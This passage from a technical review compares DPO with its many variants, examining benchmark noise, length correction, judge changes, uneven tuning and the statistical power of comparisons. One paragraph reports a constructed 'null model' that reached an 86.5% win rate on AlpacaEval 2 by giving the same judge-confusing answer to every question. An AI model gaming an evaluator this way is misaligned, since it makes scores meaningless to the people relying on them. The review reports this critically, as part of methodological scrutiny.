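$$\sqrt{\frac{0.379\times0.621}{805}}=0.017$$

or 1.7 points. Meng and colleagues report 1.4. The benchmark counts how confident the judge is in each verdict, and this makes the results of single questions vary less than wins and losses would.

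When the errors in two methods' scores are independent, the difference between the scores is less certain than either score. If each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, the difference has a standard error of 2.0, and its 95% interval extends 3.9 points to either side. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 because both methods were tested on the same questions, the interval extends 2.7 points to either side. Narrowing that to one point would take about 6,000 questions, and the interval would still not account for variation between seeds.

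Khorasani and colleagues compared DPO with γ-PO, a variant that adjusts the target margin during training, on a separate set of prompts. γ-PO won 53.6% of comparisons on 400 prompts, but its lead disappeared on 800 prompts, where it won 49.8%.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model being tested, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the question. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction for two answers of equal length. On Mistral-7B (Instruct), CPO's answers were about 80% longer than DPO's. CPO's raw win rate was 3.9 points higher, but its length-controlled win rate was 3.0 points lower.

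The apparent size of SimPO's advantage depends on the same correction. The table gives SimPO's lead over DPO in points and the length of its AlpacaEval answers relative to DPO's.

| Set-up | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (Base) | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | +26% |
| Mistral-7B (Instruct) | 5.3 | 9.9 | 4.7 | +21% |
| Llama-3-8B (Base) | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | +13% |
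| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM labels | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | −11% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sun | 2.2 | −1.8 | – | −8% |

On the Mistral models, SimPO leads clearly on every measure. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, SimPO and DPO have the same raw win rate, 47.5%, and SimPO's 5.5-point lead comes entirely from the length correction. Sun found DPO ahead on raw win rate and SimPO ahead after the correction. This can reasonably be counted as a real advantage for SimPO, since a shorter answer that wins equally often is more useful, but its size depends on how well the regression estimates how judges would compare answers of equal length. Meng and colleagues themselves observe that methods differ less when the starting model and the data are better.

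Arena-Hard, which also used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, does not penalize length. CPO beat SimPO by 1.6 points on this benchmark with Mistral-7B (Instruct), but its answers were 50% longer. Meng and colleagues suspect that the lack of a length penalty helped CPO.

### A change of judge

The original Arena-Hard judge is no longer available, so Qu and colleagues re-evaluated the trained Llama-3-8B (Base) models from the SimPO paper with GPT-4.1 as judge. They used both the original questions and the hard prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0, where the baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini.

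| Model | Original judge | GPT-4.1, original questions | GPT-4.1, Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

The SFT model went from last place to first, so every preference method now appears to have made the model worse. SimPO's 7.5-point lead over DPO shrinks to 3.8 points on the original questions and disappears on the new ones.

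On the original questions, the DPO score hardly moved while the SFT score rose by 23 points. It would be strange for a new judge alone to cause this. A different chat template or another change in how the models generated their answers could be partly responsible. The re-evaluation doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't establish that preference optimization never worked on these models. Qu and colleagues conclude only that old and new scores may not be comparable, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main results. The experiment does show that a ranking can change on re-evaluation even when nobody retrains the models.

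### Optimizing for the benchmark

A model can also score well on a benchmark without giving good answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that answered every question with the same text, which they designed to confuse the judge. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Nobody has accused DPO papers of doing anything like this, but the result shows that the length correction doesn't protect the score from the judge's other weaknesses.

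Choosing settings on the test questions is a milder and more ordinary problem. Sun ranks the best settings of a new method, DPOP, by AlpacaEval 2 score and uses the top one as the main result. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the five best settings score from 43.5 to 46.4, a range that includes SimPO's 44.0. Gao and colleagues suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to tune the share of pairs that Selective DPO keeps. They set that share at half after experiments on the benchmark's questions, with ArmoRM as the judge. Qu and colleagues were more careful and narrowed down their settings on a separate dataset first.

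High scores on AlpacaEval 2 also overstate general ability. In September 2024, the SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, higher than the 40.5% of Claude 3 Opus, a far larger and more capable model. The SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B scored 72.4%, well above the 55.0% of a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. SimPO did bring some real improvement, since it 

raised Gemma-2-9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between anonymous answers.

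### Errors that averaging keeps

If every paper made its own independent mistakes, an average over many papers would remove most of them. Mistakes that papers share don't shrink. Suppose that each reported gain is the true gain plus a shared error, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and a separate error for each paper, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The average of $k$ papers then has a standard error of

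$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}}$$

Suppose the papers share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 3 points. One paper's result then has a standard error of 3.6 points. Averaging 20 papers lowers it to 2.1, and adding more papers can't lower it below 2. Someone who assumed that all the errors were independent would calculate 0.8 for the same 20 papers and be far too confident.

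When papers copy a baseline score from an earlier paper, they also copy its error. If the DPO run in the SimPO paper scored, by chance, 2 points below DPO's average over many runs, every paper that copies that score overstates its own gain over DPO by 2 points, and the papers will seem to confirm each other. Shared training libraries can have the same effect, since a bug in a baseline's loss can lower that baseline's score in every paper that uses the code.

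A judge's bias distorts a comparison only when it affects the two methods differently. GPT-4 Turbo may favour its own answers on AlpacaEval 2, but this lowers the scores of DPO and its rivals alike, so most of the effect cancels out when they are compared. The effect doesn't cancel out if the new loss changes a feature that the judge favours. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the DPO model answers with a long list, while the SimPO model arranges similar advice under headings. They consider the SimPO answer easier to read, and many people would agree. But if the judge scores headings more highly than people do, the excess counts as a gain for SimPO in every paper that uses this judge.

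### Benchmarks in 2026

Recent papers still use AlpacaEval 2 but have few other benchmarks in common. Sun reports only AlpacaEval 2. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* adds Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, an 80-question test on which a judge scores each answer out of ten. Qu and colleagues use MT-Bench and Anthropic-HH, an older set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Khorasani and colleagues test mainly on prompts from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

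MT-Bench barely separates the methods. Meng and colleagues found in 2024 that small differences on it might be random, and both DPO and SimPO scored 7.0 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a newer comparison by Qu and colleagues, LSC-DPO, SimPO and ε-DPO (a variant that adjusts beta for each pair) all scored 6.9 with Llama-3-8B.

AlpacaEval 2 scores in the same comparison still range from 6.4 to 22.7, but much of that range comes from baselines that performed badly. DPO, R-DPO, ε-DPO and SimPO all score between 19.2 and 19.7, a difference of about four questions out of 805. LSC-DPO leads DPO by 3.5 points. With standard errors of about 1.2 points per score, which is typical at this level, that lead is roughly twice the standard error of the difference if the errors are independent, and somewhat more if they partly cancel. This is reasonable evidence that the trained LSC-DPO model beats the trained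 DPO model on these questions with this judge, but the result comes from a single set of training runs.

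## Controlled comparisons under one protocol

A few research groups have avoided the differences in setup between papers by training many methods themselves, in one codebase, from the same starting model and on the same data. If they also tune each method separately, the remaining differences in results come mostly from the loss and from noise.

### Eight methods in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). For chat, they ran SFT on UltraChat for Mistral-7B and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then trained them with each method on UltraFeedback for one epoch. They tried at least six betas for each method, usually at three or four learning rates. All their experiments took 651 GPU-days, at one to two GPU-days per run, which amounts to several hundred trained models.

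They had to change two methods to fit them into this pipeline. ORPO and ASFT normally have an SFT term in the loss and no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT into a separate stage, dropped the SFT term, and added a beta that multiplies the log-odds. A smaller experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with UltraFeedback as the only dataset, tested the first change. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

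| Version | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, from the base model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Usual loss, after separate SFT | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| No SFT term, after separate SFT | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 under the same conditions, so ORPO caught up with DPO from far behind without any change to its preference term. In the main experiment, tuning the new beta added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Without that tuning, ORPO would have finished two points below DPO instead of 1.4 above.

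The modified method isn't quite ORPO any more. Its score is a fair measure of how well ORPO's preference term works in DPO's pipeline, but someone who runs ORPO as published should expect a lower score.

### Scores at the peak

The next table gives the best result for each method on the two Llama models. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "raw" is the uncorrected win rate.

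| Method | 3B, LC | 8B, LC | 8B, raw | 8B, Arena-Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) |
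| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) |

The length-controlled scores at 8 billion parameters have standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the lead over DPO is −0.6 to 3.5 points for ORPO and −1.3 to 3.0 points for SimPO. Neither lead is distinguishable from zero, and accounting for variation between training seeds would widen both intervals.

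On raw win rate, ORPO leads DPO by 4.9 points, or 2.7 standard errors. This is suggestive at most, because even if no method truly differed from DPO, comparing seven methods on three measures would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. ORPO probably also wrote longer answers, since it is the only method whose raw win rate exceeds its length-controlled one. Still, Gorbatovski and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that every tuned method performs similarly to DPO or worse.

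Comparing these results with those in the SimPO paper shows how much a shared protocol can change the findings. Both studies used UltraChat, UltraFeedback and an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model. The table gives each method's gain over the SFT model in length-controlled win rate.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| DPO | 12.0 | 16.5 |
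| IPO | 8.2 | 17.9 |
| ORPO | 6.0 | 18.0 |

SimPO's gain hardly changed, while the methods that had done worst improved most. The spread between the four methods fell from 9.8 points to 1.5. Part of the change may come from the newer Llama version (3.1 instead of 3) and a different SFT run, but those should have helped SimPO too. A more natural explanation is that the earlier study used unsuitable settings for the other three methods.

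The amount of SFT data had a much larger effect than the choice among the pairwise losses. When Gorbatovski and colleagues increased the share of UltraChat used for SFT from 3% to 5% (about 6,200 to 10,400 conversations), the final AlpacaEval 2 score more than doubled. The methods did nearly as well with a tenth of UltraChat as with all of it.

On Reddit summarization, an easier task, the methods differed little. GPT-4o rated the 3-billion-parameter model's summaries better than the reference summaries in 90% to 93% of 500 cases for every method except ASFT, which reached 87%. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

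Results were similar with a different judge, the 2026 model Kimi K2.5. On MT-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 5.52 with ORPO, 5.31 with both DPO and SimPO, and 5.22 with IPO. The SFT model came last, at 4.14, whereas SFT came first when Qu and colleagues re-evaluated older models with GPT-4.1. Newer judges therefore don't always reverse the benefit of preference training.

### How equal the search was

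The search was more equal than in most papers, but not completely so. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the published grids contain these numbers of settings:

| Method | Settings | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | 18 each | Highest tried |
| SimPO | 7 | Only one tried |
| ORPO, ASFT | 24 each | Inside the range |
| APO-Zero | 28 | Lowest tried |
| NCA | 36 | Lowest tried |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | Lowest tried |

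Gorbatovski and colleagues tried a single learning rate for SimPO because they relied on the settings that Meng and colleagues had recommended for a similar model. The pointwise methods had 24 to 36 attempts and the pairwise methods had 7 to 24, so picking the best run should have favoured the pointwise methods, but the pairwise methods still did better.

The last column is more worrying, because the best learning rates for some methods may lie outside the grid. DPO did best at the highest rate and got steadily worse at lower ones, so a still higher rate might have raised its score. Three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest rate and might have improved below it. On Mistral-7B, six of the eight methods did best at the lowest rate.

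The reported score is also the highest in the grid, and it was measured on the same questions used to pick it. To check how much the ranking depends on one lucky run, Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the top three settings of each method. At 8 billion parameters, the averages were 27.1 for IPO, 27.0 for SimPO, 26.2 for DPO and 25.7 for ORPO. ORPO fell from first place to last among the pairwise methods because its second and third best runs averaged 24.4. All four pairwise methods still scored above the pointwise ones, which averaged between 20.3 and 22.8.

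### Testing pairwise against pointwise

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7 and the pointwise ones 22.6, a gap of 5.1 points. The same grouping appeared on Mistral-7B. To find out whether chance could produce such a split on the Llama models, Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test. They took the eight scores and calculated the gap for every way of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. There are

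$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

such divisions. If the label "pairwise" meant nothing, the real division would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 70. When all four pairwise methods score above all four pointwise ones, no other division gives as large a gap, and the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014.

| Measure | Gap at 3B (p) | Gap at 8B (p) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 (0.057) | 5.13 (0.014) |
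| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 (0.014) | 7.36 (0.014) |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 (0.014) | 4.85 (0.014) |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 0.01 (0.443) | 0.25 (0.014) |

The smallest p-value this test can return is 0.014, so a small consistent effect can produce the same p-value as a large one. The raw AlpacaEval gap is almost five times as large at 8 billion parameters as at 3 billion, but the p-values are the same. The four results at each size also come from the same eight trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations. The test also treats the methods as eight separate cases, although DPO and IPO have nearly the same loss for much of training.

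A closer comparison changes only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. ORPO and ASFT form such a pair because both use the log-odds. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs from published variants, one using AlphaPO's reshaped score and one using a score derived from forward KL, a different measure of distance from the reference model. They tested all three pairs on mathematics with Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the pairwise form's lead in average accuracy over six tests.

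| Score inside the loss | Lead at 7B | Lead at 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| AlphaPO | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Forward KL | 0.3 | 0.9 |

All six differences are positive. Those at 7 billion parameters are small enough to be noise, but those at 14 billion are several times larger than the variation from resampling the answers. Each problem has a checkable answer, so no language model judges the responses, and bias toward a particular style can't explain the result.

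### Why the pairwise form might help

The explanation that Gorbatovski and colleagues offer, a bias attached to the prompt, can be made exact. Suppose training could add the same small amount to the scores of both answers. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference $r_w-r_l$, so it would not change. For ASFT, the rate of change is

$$\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)-1$$

which is zero only when the two scores balance around zero. Take one prompt with scores of 1 and −1, and another with scores of 3 and 1. The model ranks both pairs correctly by the same margin of 2. A logistic pairwise loss is 0.13 for each. The ASFT loss is 0.63 for the first pair and 1.36 for the second, where the expression above equals 0.68, so training pulls the average of the two scores down. Lowering the average uses some of the model's capacity but does nothing for the ranking.

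Two results support this mechanism. In the 8-billion-parameter models, differences between prompts account for more of the variation in scores after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as expected if only pointwise losses remove the bias. In a toy network retrained with 1,000 seeds, all the losses produced equal accuracy when the data contained no such bias, but their accuracy differed when the researchers added it.

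The theory is less useful for prediction. It is consistent with the gap either growing or shrinking with model size, and we can't use it to predict which will happen for a given model and task. The gap grew from 3 to 8 billion parameters on chat and from 7 to 14 billion on mathematics, but shrinking gaps would also have fitted the theory. Part of the result at 14 billion parameters may have a simpler explanation. NCA and Cal-DPO both did best there at the lowest beta and the lowest learning rate in their grids, so the search may have missed their best settings.

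### A larger field on a smaller model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares more algorithms on a smaller model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. It reports more than 3,500 training runs. It lists the number of algorithms as seventeen, although its results table has eighteen rows. Most are reinforcement learning methods, but DPO, IPO, KTO, SLiC and several relatives are included. Each algorithm got the same budget of three values for each of three settings.

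The researchers chose the best runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the answers from these runs with the SFT model's answers on 200 prompts. GPO is the family of losses by Tang and colleagues, and REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. These are some of the win rates, in per cent.

| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
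|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

Spangher and colleagues list IPO and DPO among the consistently best algorithms, but only DPO's results support this. IPO ties with DPO on summarization but barely beats the SFT model on the other task, where a smaller judge scored it at 48%.

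Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even 50%. Telling two methods apart with the same reliability takes a gap of about 13 points. The 18-point gap between DPO and IPO on the second task is large enough, but most of the other gaps near the top are not.

The judge was also right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a method that truly wins a share $p$ of comparisons would appear to win

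$$q=0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)=0.3+0.4\,p$$

A real difference of 10 points between two methods would then show up as 4 points, and no method could appear to win more than 70% of comparisons, even if it won them all. GRPO's 75% exceeds that limit by only about 1.5 standard errors, so the excess could be luck. If it isn't, either the judge was more accurate on these comparisons than on average, or its mistakes favoured GRPO's style.

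This DPO also differs from ordinary DPO because it is online, meaning it collects new preferences during training instead of learning from a fixed set of preference pairs. Its strong results against reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence about ordinary DPO. Its settings are also hard to carry over. The grid for DPO includes a beta of zero, which was best on summarization, but in the standard loss a beta of zero would stop the model from learning anything. Beta must therefore stand for something else here, an extra pull toward the SFT model.

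The pairwise advantage is only partly visible in these results. DPO beats KTO, whose loss is pointwise, by 12 points on summarization and 10 on the other task. But KTO beats SLiC on both tasks, and beats IPO and GPO on the second. A pairwise form doesn't guarantee a good result, at least with three values per setting.

An earlier workshop benchmark, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, covers sixteen algorithms and shares this study's motivation and much of its design. It is probably a forerunner, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

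### The same settings for every method

A comparison can use a single codebase and still be unfair. In *Insights into Alignment* (2024, published at an ACL student workshop in 2025), Saeidi, Verma and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, using a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for every method. They tested the results on thirteen benchmarks and concluded that KTO consistently outperforms the others.

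KTO mostly leads on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After SFT, it scored 34.7%, compared with 31.3% for IPO, 30.6% for DPO and 27.9% for CPO. Without SFT, KTO scored 42.2% and DPO 36.0%. When training started from Mistral's finished chat model, CPO scored 38.5% and KTO 38.3%. From the same starting model, IPO scored highest on MT-Bench, at 7.60, and KTO and DPO tied at 7.51, although the paper's text reports KTO as the winner.

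One of the larger gaps in the results comes from a misprint. The table of reasoning benchmarks gives DPO an average of 65.6, more than three points below KTO's 68.8, but the seven DPO scores in that row average 68.3, so KTO leads by half a point. The printed figure is DPO's average on the two question-answering tests, apparently copied into the wrong table.

A beta of 0.1 was also a poor choice for at least two of the methods. On the same Mistral base model and the same two datasets, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best at 0.005 and IPO at 0.001, 20 and 100 times lower. They selected those values on chat benchmarks, so the best values for mathematics could be higher, but with a hundredfold gap it is hard to judge IPO by its scores at 0.1.

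Batch size may also explain why Saeidi and colleagues found that every method did best on MT-Bench with only 1,000 to 10,000 preference pairs. They suggest that most of the alignment happens during SFT. But they used batches of 8 pairs, so a pass through the full dataset took almost 8,000 updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues used batches of 128, which comes to fewer than 500 updates. With batches of 8, training on 1,000 to 10,000 pairs takes 125 to 1,250 updates, a range that includes the usual number. The longer runs may have trained the model for too long.

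Other studies don't reproduce KTO's lead. KTO trailed DPO by 4.0 points in the SimPO paper's Llama-3-8B (Base) set-up, by 2.3 in the comparison by Qu and colleagues, and by 10 or more in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. All three used chat or summarization instead of school mathematics, so KTO may have a real advantage on GSM8K. The experiment by Saeidi and colleagues can't establish that advantage, because it compares the methods at a single setting.

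### Choices made in passing

Researchers who need a working model sometimes try several losses and report the outcome in a sentence or two. They have less reason to favour a new loss than its inventors do, but also less reason to tune the ones they reject. The best-known case is Tülu 3 (2024), whose developers chose length-normalized DPO.

In a more recent study of personalized writing, where a model has to imitate one user's style, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with variants and found DPO more stable and better performing. Their paper, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, then keeps DPO's loss and changes how the pairs are chosen. Under simplifying assumptions, it shows that at the start of training the expected benefit of a pair is proportional to the difference in quality between its two answers, as measured by an outside score. Pairs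 whose answers differ only in the probability the model assigns them can make the writing worse for that user.

Each case comes from one model and one purpose, so neither is strong evidence about the losses in general. But both are consistent with the finding from the controlled comparisons that a practitioner loses little by staying close to DPO.

### SimPO against DPO

SimPO has the longest record of comparisons with DPO. In the table, a positive number means SimPO did better. Chat results are differences in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, except those from Ahrabian and colleagues, who compared the two methods' answers directly. Mathematics results are differences in average accuracy.

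| Study | Model | Task | SimPO's lead | Relevant differences in design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B | Chat | 3.8 to 6.4 | Inventors of SimPO; 12 settings for SimPO, 3 for DPO |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium | Chat | 3.6 (51.1% to 47.5%) | 24 settings for SimPO, 5 for DPO |
| Sun | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Chat | 2.2 | DPO ahead by 1.8 without the length correction |
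| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.8 | 7 settings for SimPO, 18 for DPO |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Chat | 0.5 | One learning rate for all methods |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Chat | −0.4 | One learning rate for all methods |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | −0.9 | Full search for both |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | −1.1 | Different training data; GPT-4.1 as judge |
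| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | −1.3 | SimPO's best beta was the highest tried |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | −1.3 | SimPO's best beta was the highest tried |

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tested SimPO, which neither Spangher et al. nor Saeidi et al. did, and found that the rankings of methods change with model size.

The range of betas tried for DPO probably accounts for some of the largest leads over it. Meng and colleagues tried no beta below 0.01 for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched a wider grid and found that DPO did best at 0.003 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and at 0.005 on Mistral-7B, both below that limit. Tuning can't account for everything, because Ahrabian and colleagues also stopped at 0.01 and found only a small lead for SimPO.

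On mathematics, SimPO scored lower than DPO even though up to 264 combinations of settings were tried for it, against 24 for DPO. Most of the gap came from one test at each model size. At 7 billion parameters, GSM8K accounted for more than half of it (83.0% for DPO, 78.9% for SimPO). At 14 billion, Minerva accounted for 70% (23.7% for DPO, 18.2% for SimPO), and the two methods were within a third of a point of each other on three of the other five tests. Across four repetitions with new sampling seeds, the average gap was well beyond the noise of generating answers. But the untrained base model's scores also vary across those seeds, so the repetitions measure variation in the sampled answers, not variation from retraining. A second training run could move either average, and a beta above 20 might have helped SimPO.

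The best betas suggest that tuning brought the two methods to similar effective settings. By the conversion given earlier, SimPO's beta should be DPO's multiplied by roughly the number of tokens in an answer. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral-7B and the two Qwen models, the best SimPO beta was 333, 400, 200 and 400 times the best DPO beta, respectively. A few hundred tokens is an ordinary length for a chat answer or a worked solution.

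## A test of twenty variants and its null result

The controlled comparisons above mostly use one training run per setting. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Xiaoyi Li tested more losses, training DPO and 19 variants with five seeds each, and found no variant significantly better than DPO. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one percentage point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. The advice is sensible, but the experiment was far too small to detect a one-point difference.

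### One hundred runs

All 100 runs started from the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. Each run updated every weight for three epochs on synthetic preference pairs, in batches of eight prompts. The models were tested on GSM8K and always chose the most probable next token, so their answers contained no sampling noise. Li gave each variant a single setting, described as its published default. A run took 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU.

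These are the main rows of the results, in per cent. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference from DPO at least this large if the two methods had the same true average.

| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
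| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| β-DPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.115 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

DPO came twelfth of the twenty. It isn't always clear which method a name refers to. For example, the documentation of oxRL, Li's training framework, describes ODPO as "Offset DPO", which changes the margin, but the results table lists ODPO under data augmentation.

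### Correcting for nineteen tests

The usual threshold of 0.05 accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. Over 19 independent tests of methods that are all equal to DPO, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1-0.95^{19}=0.62$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are related, as these are because they all use the same five DPO runs. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at this threshold, and it is worse. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a more lenient correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, gives the same result.

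The p-values don't support Li's summary of the table, "the upside is noise, the downside is real". Without the correction, ORPO and DPOP are significantly better than DPO and AlphaPO is significantly worse, all on about equally strong evidence. None of these differences remains significant after the correction. The only firm evidence of a downside comes from SimPO.

### What five seeds can detect

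Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. The paper states that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of one point or more, which it equates with 0.8 standard deviations. But DPO's standard deviation is 2.27 points, so 0.8 standard deviations is 1.8 points, and five seeds can't reliably detect a difference of either size. The next table gives the power of a standard t-test with five runs per method, assuming both methods vary as much as DPO does.

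| Threshold | Difference detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 standard deviations (4.6 points) | about 10% |
| 0.0026 | 3.4 standard deviations (7.7 points) | below 1% |

If all 19 variants had truly beaten DPO by one point, Li would almost certainly have found the same absence of significant winners.

ORPO's result shows how much the experiment leaves open. The standard error of its lead is

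$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2+2.27^2}{5}}=1.05$$

The 95% interval extends about 2.65 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 1.3 to 6.9 points. After correction for 19 tests, it runs from about −2 to 10 points. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage or with one larger than those claimed for most DPO variants.

Li also argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion, and cites the standardized effect size of the top variant, ORPO, which is 2.48 standard deviations. But this effect size is evidence against that claim. If the estimate is right, a single ORPO run would beat a single DPO run about 96% of the time. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since ORPO is the best of 19, but an effect this large in a small sample is a reason to collect more data.

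The intervals do support the weaker conclusion that a variant is unlikely to beat DPO by much more than ten points at these settings, though most published gains are smaller than that. ORPO's interval has the highest upper end of all 19, and it doesn't extend much past ten points.

More runs would have been affordable. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a one-point difference with 80% power at the corrected threshold takes about 153 runs per method, or 3,060 runs for 20 methods. Training would take roughly 900 GPU-hours. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes, that would cost about $2,800 before evaluation, compared with $705 for the whole study.

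An improvement that would take less compute is to run DPO more times than each variant, because DPO's average enters every comparison. With 19 comparisons, the most efficient number of DPO runs is about $\sqrt{19}=4.4$ times the number for each variant. If all methods vary equally, seventeen extra DPO runs would have reduced the standard error of every difference by 22%.

### Testing for equivalence

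To support the claim that two losses perform the same, a researcher first has to set an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". The margin should be fixed before looking at the data. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference below $-m$ and the other to rule out a true difference above $+m$. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

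The hinge loss came closest to DPO, with a difference of 0.11 points, but the 90% interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 2.9. This is too wide to establish that even these two methods are within two points of each other.

If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per method needed for 80% power is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.645+1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

The last column below uses this formula with DPO's standard deviation and a small upward adjustment for small samples.

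| Margin, in points | Variants equivalent to DPO in Li's data | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | about 90 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 23 |
| 3 | 1 of 19 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 of 19 | 5 |

Five seeds were enough to test for equivalence within five points. Testing for equivalence within one point, the margin that would match Li's claim, would take about 90 runs per method if the methods are truly identical, and about 255 if they differ by half a point.

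### Do the variants differ at all?

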